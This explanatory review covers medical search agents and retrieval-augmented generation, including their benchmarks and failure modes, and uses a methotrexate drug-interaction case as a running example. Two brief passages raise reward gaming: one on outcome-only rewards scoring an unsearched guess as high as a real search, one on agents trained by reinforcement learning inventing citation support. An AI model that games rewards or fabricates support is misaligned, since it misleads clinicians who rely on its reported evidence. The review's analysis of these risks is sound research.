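# Search agents for medical question answering: gains in multi-step reasoning and the risk of unverified clinical inference

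## How language models search medical sources to answer questions

A medical search agent is a language model that searches medical literature, guidelines or patient records, often in several rounds, before it answers a clinical question. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how writing continues, and it can answer questions in ordinary language. Without a search tool, it can draw only on its model memory, meaning what it can state from training alone. This memory includes nothing published after training ended. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of search agents of every kind, that models also tend to make facts up when a question is new or obscure. Such questions come up regularly in medicine.

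Developers connect models to outside sources. A model that can search more than once can follow up on what it finds, which matters when one fact becomes relevant only because of another. But this ability also creates a risk that an agent will gather good references, reason its way to a diagnosis and give it to a doctor before the diagnosis has been tested against evidence from the patient.

### One case and two linked facts

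A hypothetical patient has used methotrexate for years to control rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination, for a skin infection. Some days later the patient has mouth ulcers and a fever. Which test should come first?

The answer is a full blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets. Reaching it takes two steps, starting with the drug interaction. Methotrexate blocks an enzyme that cells need to turn folate into a form they can use to make DNA. Trimethoprim blocks the same enzyme, sulfamethoxazole blocks an earlier step in the pathway, and the combination also slows the kidneys' removal of methotrexate. Pathak (2025), in *Fatal Flaw in the Folate Pathway*, reports that the body's exposure to methotrexate rises by an average of 66%, based on a study of children with leukaemia. The second step is the effect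 on bone marrow. Marrow cells divide fast, so a shortage of usable folate stops them making blood cells, and a patient with too few white cells is prone to infection.

Medsafe's *Interaction reminder* (2022), a notice from New Zealand's medicines regulator, lists mouth ulcers, sore throat and fever among the symptoms of marrow suppression in patients on both drugs. It recommends monitoring the full blood count. The 2026 guidance from bpacnz, a New Zealand organisation that publishes advice for prescribers, also recommends a full blood count when someone on methotrexate develops mouth ulcers.

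Doctors who knew only part of this chain have made mistakes. *A deadly prescription* (Hamid, Lashari and colleagues, 2018) describes a 68-year-old woman whose hospital team stopped the antibiotic but at first blamed it alone for her ulcers and low white count. Over the next two days, the count fell from 3.2 to 1.9 thousand cells per microlitre. The team identified the interaction after consulting a haematologist, and she recovered after receiving folinic acid, which bypasses the blocked enzyme. Pathak's patient, aged 69, died on her fifth day in hospital. A haematologist had attributed her condition to sepsis and neutropenic fever (fever in a patient with very few white cells), and nobody gave her folinic acid. The team had measured the methotrexate in her blood at 0.07 micromoles per litre, below the usual danger threshold of 0.1, and Pathak suspects that this result falsely reassured them.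 At arthritis doses, blood levels track toxicity poorly, so a methotrexate level is a poor first test.

### Searching once

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called the retriever picks passages from an outside collection, called the corpus, for a language model to use before it answers. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), for example, introduces Deep-DxSearch, a diagnostic agent whose corpus combines over 16,000 disease profiles from guidelines, more than 150,000 patient records and over 27 million items of biomedical literature.

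A common type of retriever turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, up to a limit the developer sets. Other retrievers match keywords, and some systems combine the two methods.

The simplest design, single retrieval, searches once with the question as the query and then answers. Mishra and colleagues object that it searches before doing any reasoning. The results depend on how the user worded the question, and the system cannot search again if the passages are poor. Fetching more passages at once helps little, because models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

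Single retrieval might well succeed for the methotrexate patient if the retriever ranks Medsafe's notice near the top, because the notice contains both links in the chain. But the question mentions ulcers and fever as well as two drugs, so the retriever could just as easily return pages on the causes of mouth ulcers and on infections in people with arthritis. The model would then have to recall the drug interaction from memory or miss it.

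### Searching in a loop

A search agent replaces the fixed sequence with a loop. The model reasons about what it has, takes an action such as sending a query, receives the result (the observation) and reasons again. Mishra and colleagues credit this pattern to ReAct, a prompting method named for reasoning and acting. *How AI agents search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of running the loop. In some agents, the model writes its query between special tags, which trigger the search. In others, the model calls a search function with the query.

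By the definition of Mishra and colleagues, having a retriever does not make a system an agent. It must also have a policy, which is whatever determines the next step from the record so far. Their notation helps to keep the parts separate. Let Mₜ be the working memory at step t, roughly all the text that the model can see at that point. M₀ holds only the question. Given Mₜ, the policy selects an action aₜ: retrieve, reason, use some other tool, or stop. A search brings back an observation oₜ₊₁, and the system adds it to the memory to form Mₜ₊₁. The trajectory is the full record of the run:

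τ = (M₀, a₀, o₁, M₁, a₁, o₂, M₂, …, Mₙ)

After the stop action the model writes its answer from Mₙ.

In the methotrexate case, M₀ contains the patient's story and the question about the first test. The agent reasons that the new drug is the likely cause and searches for an interaction between methotrexate and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (a₀). The retriever returns a passage on bone marrow suppression (o₁). With that passage in M₁, the agent has a reason to search for the first investigation for suspected marrow suppression (a₁), which would have made little sense before. The retriever returns guidance recommending a full blood count (o₂), and the agent stops and answers. Strictly, reasoning is a separate action, but this example includes it in the queries.

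Trajectories can be much longer than this. Pezzuti and colleagues collected 1.02 million trajectories from open-source agents working on general, non-medical questions. The agents made as many as 186 retriever calls for a single question, whereas people make about two searches per session. An agent may also answer without searching.

### Learning when to search

A developer can shape the policy by writing instructions into the prompt or by changing the model itself through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a training question and produces a trajectory, which a program then gives a score called the reward. Training adjusts the model so that the choices in high-scoring trajectories become more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many questions and doesn't require examples of correct searches. One widely used method,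 GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each trajectory relative to others for the same question.

The agent learns whatever behavior is rewarded. Mishra and colleagues state the general aim as the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for each step, to account for delay, computation and fees. This is an outcome-only reward, so two trajectories that end in the same answer can differ in reward only through their step penalties. A process reward also gives credit for intermediate steps, such as finding a relevant passage or asking an informative question.

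In the methotrexate case, an agent could guess the correct test, a full blood count, without searching, because it is one of the most common tests in medicine and a reasonable choice for almost any patient with a fever. A reward based only on the final answer would score that agent as high as one that finds the interaction, and higher if the reward penalizes searches.

### What the common tests score

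Researchers compare medical models on a few shared tests. The descriptions below follow *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tested many models side by side.

| Test | Contents | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing examination | Share of correct choices |
| MedMCQA | Multiple-choice questions from Indian medical examinations, 4,183 in the usual test portion | Share of correct choices |
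| PubMedQA | 1,000 questions that call for reasoning over biomedical research literature, with fixed answer options | Share of correct choices |
| Medical MMLU | Six medical and biological subjects, such as anatomy and professional medicine, from a broad general-knowledge test | Share of correct choices |
| HealthBench | 5,000 open-ended health questions and conversations | Quality and safety of the reply, as a language model judges it against clinicians' written criteria |
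| Diagnosis from case records | Cases from journals or hospitals; one such test, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 | Correct diagnosis; in some tests also the choice of examinations and treatment |

The first four benchmarks do not score the reasoning that leads to an answer. Ren and colleagues observe that accuracy on final answers reveals little about that reasoning. HealthBench assesses more of the reply, but the model that grades it has its own biases and can miss subtle medical errors. Examination questions also include the relevant findings from the start, so the model being tested never has to decide what to ask the patient. When Ren and colleagues built a test from real hospital data, they found a wide gap between examination scores and accuracy on clinical decisions.

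Some case-record tests withhold findings at first. MIMIC-CDM, with 2,400 cases, requires the model to request information as it goes. MedChain also includes a simulated patient whom the model must question. In such tests, the model's answer can depend on patient information it obtains after it has begun to form a conclusion, which is much closer to how doctors work.

### How clinicians test a diagnosis

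The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until the explanation is satisfactory. Once they have narrowed the candidates to one or two, they move to what the report calls diagnostic verification. They check whether the leading diagnosis accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether one diagnosis is enough. The patient's response to treatment also adds information to the cycle.

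Psychologists call this way of working hypothetico-deductive reasoning. In the 1970s, researchers observed physicians and students thinking aloud during staged consultations. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, they found that physicians form one or a few hypotheses early and then collect information to confirm or refute them. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* describes an intermediate step of prediction, in which clinicians deduce the logical consequences of each hypothesis and then test those consequences by further investigation. In *Not so elementary*, Sooknanan and Seemungal describe the process as abduction, which proposes an explanation, deduction, which works out which tests bear on it, and induction, which compares the claim with the facts.

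The hypothesis for the methotrexate patient is marrow suppression. This would lower the patient's blood cell counts, so a normal count today would be strong evidence against it.

Some findings reduce diagnostic uncertainty more than others. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, measures this uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely diagnoses have an uncertainty of 2 bits. A finding that raises one of them to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each lowers the uncertainty by 0.64 bits, to 1.36. A test whose result is almost certain beforehand provides almost no information, however accurate it is.

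This account covers only part of medical practice. Willis notes that most diagnosis in primary care is intuitive, with experienced doctors recognising a pattern before they analyse it. The early studies also found that students and experts used the same method, and that experts differed mainly in having better hypotheses to test.

### A working definition of closed-loop verification

Closed-loop verification here means checking a hypothesis against evidence that could refute it, where the result can change the answer. This working definition borrows from the clinical cycle, and the literature has no settled term for the idea. Pathak's patient was tested, but a low methotrexate level could not rule out toxicity, so the test did not meet the first condition. An agent that requests a blood count and then gives the same diagnosis whatever the result would fail the second.

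Papers often use the terms "loop" and "verification" loosely. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey, divides the work of medical agents into planning, action, interaction and verification, where verification means that the model checks its own output. The Deep-DxSearch paper describes closing the diagnostic loop by seeking out missing information, which the agent looks for in guidelines, the records of earlier patients and the literature.

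*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the definition. It describes a closed loop in which a model must compare every candidate diagnosis with every item of evidence in the case and reject at least half the candidates before it may conclude. The evidence can rule out a candidate, but the model has all of it from the start. In tests on 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine, the procedure raised one model's scores by about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, entirely by enabling it to complete runs that would otherwise not have finished. It lowered the scores of two models that already gave orderly answers by roughly 0.09 to 0.12.

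For search agents, the most important distinction is between errors that documents can correct and those that only information from the patient can correct. In Mishra and colleagues' formal model, the agent tries to discover the hidden knowledge in the corpus. If the corpus holds only general medical texts, information about the patient enters only once, as part of the question in M₀. A passage can overturn a general belief, such as that two drugs are safe together, and prompt the agent to search again, but no guideline or journal article contains this patient's white cell count. Even an older result from the patient's record may not help, because bpacnz warns that marrow suppression can begin abruptly after routine monitoring has shown normal results.

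The agent's answer to the methotrexate question was still reasonable, because the user asked for a test and the agent named the one that could prove its suspicion wrong. The National Academies also point out that doctors can properly begin treatment before a diagnosis is certain. But if the user had asked for a diagnosis, the agent could have answered "methotrexate toxicity" based on the same two searches, without a blood count anywhere in the trajectory.

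## What a single retrieval adds and where it fails

Researchers have mostly judged single retrieval, the simpler design they compare with search agents, by its final answers. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) introduced MedRAG, a toolkit for building such systems, and a test of them on five sets of questions. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose by as much as 18% in that test. But the three examination sets had no labels showing which documents held the evidence, so nobody could check whether the passages retrieved for those questions were useful.

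In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a Yale-led team (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) has since had eighteen medical experts do this checking by hand, following the evidence from the search to the finished answer. The latest version of the paper, from December 2026, reports 80,482 annotations on 200 queries and 800 responses.

### From one query to sixteen passages

Half of the 200 queries were questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform, and the other half were multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, each answered every query once without retrieval and once with it, producing 800 responses.

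With retrieval, the query went unchanged to MedCPT, a retriever trained on search logs from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. MedCPT compared the query with 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages and smaller collections of textbooks, clinical guidelines and reference articles. The 16 closest passages went into the model's prompt, which also included an instruction to cite references for statements that needed authoritative support.

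Kim and colleagues judged the passages against a list of must-have statements, meaning facts that an adequate answer cannot omit. To make the list, they broke an expert's answer to each query into single facts and picked out the essential ones. Clinicians had already done this for the patient questions. GPT-4o did it for the examination questions, and a medical student who repeated the work on 293 statements agreed with the model 80.9% of the time.

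For the methotrexate patient, the must-have statements might be that the antibiotic makes methotrexate more toxic, that the combination can suppress the bone marrow, and that a full blood count should come first. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partially. An article on common causes of mouth ulcers would be close to the query in meaning but would count as irrelevant unless it mentioned the interaction or the blood count.

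Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with these statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows rated the responses without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

### Where the evidence went missing

Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, an average of three to four per query, and for 31% of queries none of the 16 was relevant. Together, the 16 passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements, so the model still had to rely on what it learned in training for most of what an adequate answer required.

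The models then left some of the useful evidence uncited. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of must-have statements, and those Llama-3.1-8B cited covered 22.1%. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Llama also produced many more references that the annotators could not verify.

Retrieval made the responses worse overall. The share of responses free of factual errors fell by up to 6.0 percentage points, though this measure is strict because one false statement fails the whole response. Completeness, the share of must-have statements that a response covered, fell by up to 5.3 percentage points. Even doctors found factuality hard to judge, and agreement was only moderate when a second annotator re-rated a sample of statements. However, the same person rated all four responses to a query, so a strict or lenient annotator would have affected the responses both with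 and without retrieval.

Responses were more likely to omit a must-have statement when the retrieved passages lacked evidence for it or the model did not cite that evidence. Models sometimes omitted facts that they had included when answering without retrieval. Statements that cited irrelevant passages were more likely to be false. For example, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and did not address safety. In another case, when a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included this material in its reply.

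These are associations, and a query that is hard to search for may also be hard to answer. An experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues gives stronger evidence that irrelevant passages lower accuracy. They selected 100 biomedical research questions for which a language model judged that every retriever had found enough information to answer. With passages from a keyword retriever, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% to 66%. When they mixed in 20 unrelated documents, it fell to 26%. All five models did worse with the mixed documents than with no retrieval.

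### Why the question makes a poor query

The text that a doctor needs may have little in common with the patient's description. *R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this problem with 876 queries. The relevant documents match a diagnosis or conclusion that the query often does not mention and the searcher has to infer. The team scored 15 retrievers from 0 to 100 on how well they placed relevant documents among their first ten results. The best scored 31.4. MedCPT scored 9.0, below the 15.1 of a simple keyword method, and only 2.0 on examination questions that called for a diagnosis.

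When the keyword method searched with a hypothetical answer passage written by GPT-4o instead of the question itself, its score rose from 15.1 to 37.7. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that were better at guessing the underlying answer retrieved better documents. This kind of search therefore depends on the model memory it is meant to supplement.

### A repair in two parts

Kim and colleagues used a similar method to repair their pipeline. The model first answers from memory, and its reasoning and answer become the search query. A filter then removes passages that seem unhelpful, and the model writes its final answer from the original question and the remaining passages. The team trained the filter, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,200 query–passage pairs labelled by the experts. It still made many mistakes, scoring 0.62 out of 1 on F1, a measure that counts both irrelevant passages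 kept and relevant ones removed. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 0.44 on the same task.

The team calls the repaired pipeline "enhanced RAG" and the original one "conventional RAG." They tested both on questions they had not used in the repair.

The first set had 2,374 questions from five benchmarks, including MedQA and MedMCQA. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.9% without retrieval, 56.0% with conventional RAG and 60.5% with enhanced RAG, which combines the new query and the filter. Compared with no retrieval, the new query alone added 4.8 points, the filter alone added 3.9, and the two together added 6.6.

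The JAMA Clinical Challenges are closer to clinical work. Each of the 1,278 cases describes a patient and offers four options for the diagnosis or the next step. The models received the text without the images. Conventional RAG slightly lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, but the drops could be due to chance. Enhanced RAG raised the scores by 5.0, 3.5 and 2.0 points, respectively.

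The third test used 2,019 dermatology consultation records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the models had to produce their own ranked list of diagnoses. With enhanced RAG, Llama-3.1-8B's first diagnosis matched a documented one in 54.7% of cases, 10.5 percentage points more than without retrieval. Conventional RAG improved the same model by 8.2 points. Llama-3.1-70B gained 5.3 points with enhanced RAG but showed no clear gain with conventional RAG.

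Dermatologists also reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's lists for 40 of these patients without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 46.7% of its top three diagnoses appropriate with enhanced RAG, 40.8% with conventional RAG and 36.7% without retrieval. The sample was too small to establish that enhanced RAG was better than conventional RAG. With each method, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

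The repair left many of the original faults. When annotators checked 27 JAMA cases stage by stage, 53.7% of the top eight passages were relevant, compared with 41.7% before the repair. But 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. In six cases, none of the top eight passages was relevant, compared with five cases with conventional RAG.

In one child's case, the model initially favoured infection with parvovirus B19, so its new query returned material on parvovirus. The child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, and the search found no evidence for it. A query based on the model's own guess tends to return support for that guess. Closed-loop verification would require a search for evidence that could refute it.

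### Stronger models gain less

Retrieval generally helped less when a model was already more accurate without it, and it did not help the two best models. The table gives each model's accuracy without retrieval, in percent, and the change in percentage points with each kind of retrieval. Kim and colleagues ran only four of the nine models on the JAMA cases.

| Model | Benchmarks: memory | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG | JAMA: memory | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG |
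|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 | – | – | – |
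| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

GPT-5.4, the strongest of the nine models, answered 85.4% of the JAMA cases correctly from memory. Conventional RAG lowered this to 80.4%, and enhanced RAG recovered most of the loss. With enhanced RAG, the model still scored 1.0 point lower on the benchmarks than it did from memory, but that gap could be due to chance, so enhanced RAG probably neither harmed nor helped this model.

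Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models have already learned most of what is in the usual medical collections, so retrieved passages add little, but a misleading one can still draw the model away from a correct answer. The test questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores when answering from memory. To check, they looked for questions that the models could reproduce word for word, and excluding the few they found made no material difference. The team ran only the two Llama models, not the strongest ones, on the dermatology test because the hospital's records could not leave its own computers. It is therefore unknown whether the pattern holds for real patient records.

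Other studies found different patterns. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models on ten sets of questions, and retrieval usually changed scores by no more than a point or two. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval hurt small models most. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection it searched, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B never lost more than 1.6 points. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark with tasks in English and Chinese, reports that larger models benefit more from retrieval.

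These results are hard to compare. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA in tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues but 67.2% in tests by Kim and colleagues, so the conditions must have differed a good deal. Size is also only a rough guide to how much medical knowledge a model has, since Qwen3.5-9B scores higher without retrieval than Llama-3.1-70B in the table above.

Retrieval can help even a strong model a lot when its memory lacks the answer. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 639 questions from published reports of unusual cases in which doctors had to go beyond standard guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% correctly from memory and about 82% with retrieved case reports. GPT-5.2 also helped write the questions and graded the answers, though physicians who checked 100 of the grades agreed with 93%.

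The conditions favoured retrieval, because the collection contained the report behind every question. Lee and colleagues had changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, without changing the correct answer. A doctor with a truly new case can't count on finding such a report. Still, the result fits Kim and colleagues' explanation of their own result, that retrieval helps most when it supplies something the model doesn't know.

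### Separating faults in search from faults in use

A wrong answer may come from a poor search or from poor use of good passages, and an accuracy score doesn't show which. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) checks whether the retrieved passages for each question contain the correct answer and whether the response keeps to those passages. It applies this method to Llama-3.1-8B on 59 questions about US preventive care guidelines, with three passages per question. Retrieval raised accuracy from 35% to 71%.

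| | Response keeps to the passages | Response departs from the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the answer | 49.2% ("effective use") | 8.5% ("information blindness") |
| Passages lack the answer | 33.9% ("lucky guess") | 8.5% ("correct rejection") |

Some responses labeled "lucky guess" may have been wrong, despite the name. The labels depend on a language model's rating of how closely each response followed the passages and don't take correctness into account. Of the 59 responses, 49 were labeled "effective use" or "lucky guess", but the model answered only 42 questions correctly, so at least seven of those 49 responses were wrong.

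The passages contained the answer to 34 questions, and the model answered 42 correctly. So at least eight correct answers had no support in the retrieved text and presumably came from the model's memory. Software judged whether a passage contained the answer by matching words and meaning, and it may have missed some paraphrases.

The 20 "lucky guess" responses also cast doubt on the faithfulness rating. The language model acting as judge scored them as faithful to their passages, even though the passages apparently did not contain the answer. A developer relying on this score alone would have concluded that the system was well grounded in its sources.

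In five cases (8.5%), the search succeeded but the model failed to use the result, which better retrieval would not fix. Lee and colleagues found similar faults when they gave models the exact case report behind each question. For GPT-5.2 and three other general-purpose models, more than 40% of the remaining errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question, such as adding later treatments when the question asked for a single step.

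### What fixed pipelines leave untested

The pipelines in Kim et al. and Sivakumar et al. search once for every question, including those the model could answer without help. Even enhanced RAG writes its query before reading any passages. An agent could skip the search for such questions, which might have prevented GPT-5.4's losses. It could also search again when the first passages are irrelevant, like those about a comic-book character. But each new search can bring in more irrelevant text.

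Neither team tested agents, so their results can't show which effect would be larger. Lee and colleagues did try two models that plan their own research, which scored 53.5% and 19.9% on the rare cases, far below the best single-retrieval results, but two systems are too few to judge the whole approach.

Kim and colleagues annotated whether a cited passage contained information that the answer needed, but did not check whether it supported the particular claim that cited it. Their figures therefore do not measure how often a model invents support, which is a separate concern with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

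None of the models in these pipelines could ask for another finding about the patient, such as the blood count in the methotrexate case.

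## Searching again: follow-up queries and reflection on passages

A search agent can recover from a poor first search if the model uses the results to write a better query. The simplest way to get this behaviour is to ask for it in the prompt. Developers can also train a model on worked examples that show when to search and how to grade a passage. Neither approach needs reinforcement learning, and researchers had built medical versions of both by 2024.

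Both approaches assume that a model can detect when the retrieved evidence is wrong or incomplete. But the same model usually writes the query, judges the evidence, and writes the answer, so it may accept its own mistake.

### Follow-up questions

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, introduced i-MedRAG, which prompts a model to break a medical question into smaller ones. The developer sets the number of rounds and the number of queries per round. The procedure then runs as follows:

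1. The model reads the question and writes its first queries.
2. For each query, the retriever MedCPT fetches passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of clinical review articles. The model answers the query from those passages.
3. The program adds the query and its answer to a running history. It leaves out the passages, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.
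4. The model reads the question and the history, considers what is still missing, and writes new queries.
5. After the last round, the model answers the original question from the history.

The methotrexate search described earlier follows the same pattern. Once the history shows that the two drugs together can suppress the bone marrow, the model can search for the test that detects this suppression.

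A bad first answer would shape the second query just as strongly. Suppose the model first searched for mouth ulcers after trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and the answer was that the antibiotic alone had caused them, as the hospital team in *A deadly prescription* initially thought. The next query might then be about treating a reaction to the antibiotic and leave out methotrexate.

Xiong and colleagues report an example with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The examination question describes a man with bladder cancer who has lost some hearing after chemotherapy. It asks how the responsible drug attacks the cancer but does not name the drug. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 chose the wrong mechanism. With single retrieval, it answered that the mechanism could not be determined. When it used i-MedRAG, its first two queries found nothing useful, but the third, about which drug for this cancer can damage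 hearing, identified cisplatin. The fourth, about how cisplatin works, led to the correct choice, cross-linking of DNA.

On MedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% without retrieval, 66.6% with single retrieval and 69.7% with i-MedRAG. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 64.7%, 66.5% and 73.6%, although the paper's text also gives the last figure as 75.0%. On the medical part of MMLU, where questions need fewer steps, i-MedRAG beat single retrieval by only 0.4 points with either model. Extra rounds of follow-up queries tended to raise accuracy on MedQA, but on MMLU accuracy levelled off or fell after one or two rounds.

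The method also uses far more computation than single retrieval, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of queries. Extra computation alone can often make a model more accurate, by having it answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Xiong and colleagues list a published score of 61.3% for GPT-3.5 with such voting. But in their own tests, GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% without voting, so the conditions must have differed, and these scores cannot be used to determine whether follow-up questions beat voting.

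### Grading passages with special tokens

*Self-RAG* (2023) introduced a way to train the judgement into the model. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Self-RAG adds "reflection tokens" to the vocabulary, and the model produces them alongside its ordinary text, which it writes in segments. They record four judgements:

| Judgement | What the model decides | Possible values |
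|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether to retrieve passages | Yes, no or continue |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps to answer the question | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether a passage backs the statements in the answer | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer is a useful response | 1 to 5 |

The support token is close to an entailment test in which the model judges its own text. A related design, Corrective RAG, adds an evaluator that grades each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the system searches the web if no document is graded correct. If any are, it removes irrelevant sentences and answers from what remains.

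*Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-BioRAG, the medical version of Self-RAG. The team collected about 120,000 biomedical instructions with answers and had GPT-4 label 5,000 of them with reflection tokens. They trained a "critic" model to imitate these labels, then used it to label the whole collection. After removing examples with invalid labels, they trained a second model on the remaining 84,000 or so to write answers and reflection tokens together. The critic is not used after training, so the finished model's judgements imitate GPT-4's indirectly, through the critic's labels.

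When a question arrives, the model first estimates the probability of "yes" and of "no" for the need to retrieve. It searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > 0.2

The low threshold favours searching. MedCPT then supplies ten passages, and the model scores each one:

S = w₁ · s(relevance) + w₂ · s(support) + w₃ · s(usefulness)

Each s is the probability of the best value for that judgement, divided by the total probability of all its values. If the model gives "fully supported" a probability of 0.6, "partially" 0.3 and "not at all" 0.1, then s(support) is 0.6. Jeong and colleagues weighted the three judgements equally. The model uses the score to choose the best of ten passages, but the procedure has no step for writing a new query if all ten are poor.

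Self-BioRAG is built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Llama 2 averaged 39.3% across MedQA, MedMCQA and medical MMLU without retrieval and 40.7% with a single retrieval, while Self-BioRAG averaged 46.5%. Little of the gain came from reflection. When components were removed one after another, accuracy fell by 1.3 points without the reflection tokens, another 1.6 with Wikipedia in place of the medical collections, another 1.5 with a general-purpose retriever, and another 2.9 without the biomedical training examples. The order of removal can affect these shares, but the original Self-RAG, which has the reflection tokens and no medical training, averaged only 37.8%, less than Llama 2 without retrieval.

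The model was also unreliable at deciding when to search. It chose to search on only 8% to 12% of the questions, depending on the test. This worked well on MedQA, where the model scored 43.6%, against 40.1% when the team forced a search every time. On MedMCQA, it scored 42.1% when it chose for itself, almost the same as when it never searched (41.9%), and 47.2% when forced to search. It must have skipped the search on many questions where one would have helped.

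A worked example shows a limit of the support judgement. A 27-year-old woman has acne, excess hair, infrequent periods and a family history of diabetes. The model correctly chose polycystic ovarian syndrome, using a passage about a 17-year-old with that diagnosis and a similar family history. The passage shows only that another patient with some of the same features had the condition. Neither the passage nor the model's explanation gives a reason to exclude ovarian hyperthecosis, a related disorder that was also among the options. None of the four tokens records whether the evidence rules out a competing diagnosis.

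### Searching where candidate answers disagree

A model's confidence is one possible signal that it needs to search. Ren and colleagues describe Med-Gemini, a medical model from Google, which searches when its uncertainty passes a threshold. But models can be confident and wrong. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflict to Consensus*, use disagreement among several answers as the signal instead. Their system, MA-RAG, works in rounds:

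1. The model writes eight candidate answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ. In the first round it has no passages.
2. If all eight reach the same conclusion, the system stops and returns it.
3. Otherwise, the model reads the candidates, identifies what they disagree about and writes four queries. A keyword search and a reranking step supply two passages for each query.
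4. A small classifier scores the candidates and ranks them from best to worst.
5. The model reads the question, the new passages and the ranked candidates with their scores, then writes eight new answers.

The process can continue for eight rounds, after which the most common answer becomes the final one. Suppose some candidate answers for the methotrexate patient were a full blood count and others were a methotrexate level. The model could then search for whether blood levels of methotrexate predict toxicity at arthritis doses, a query the original question would not suggest.

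Disagreement can reveal an error even when no candidate is right. In one of the paper's examples, two candidates gave different wrong answers about which structure in the embryo gives rise to a nerve in the throat. The model then wrote a query on that question. Three larger language models also checked the queries for a sample of questions. With four queries per question, they rated the full set as reflecting real contradictions in about 84% of cases.

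Wu and colleagues tested MA-RAG mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on seven multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy was 55.4% when the model answered from memory, 56.8% with a single retrieval and 62.2% with MA-RAG. On MedXpertQA, a hard test with ten options per question, the scores were 16.1%, 17.3% and 22.2%. The larger Qwen3-32B averaged 64.7% from memory and 70.2% with MA-RAG.

The team then built the system up one part at a time:

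| System, with Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer from memory | 55.4 |
| Repeated rounds of revising candidates, without search | 58.7 |
| The same, with queries based on disagreement | 60.6 |
| The same, with candidates ranked by the classifier | 62.2 |

Almost half the gain came from revision without any search. Searching added 1.9 points, and only part of that came from how the model wrote its queries. In another test without the ranking step, searching once with the original question and keeping the same passages through every round scored 59.8%, 0.8 points below the system that wrote new queries from disagreements. Searching with the original question first and then adding the new queries scored 61.5%, better than either alone.

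Most of the gain came with the second round. The full system scored 57.5% after one round, which involves no retrieved passages, 61.5% after two and 62.1% after four.

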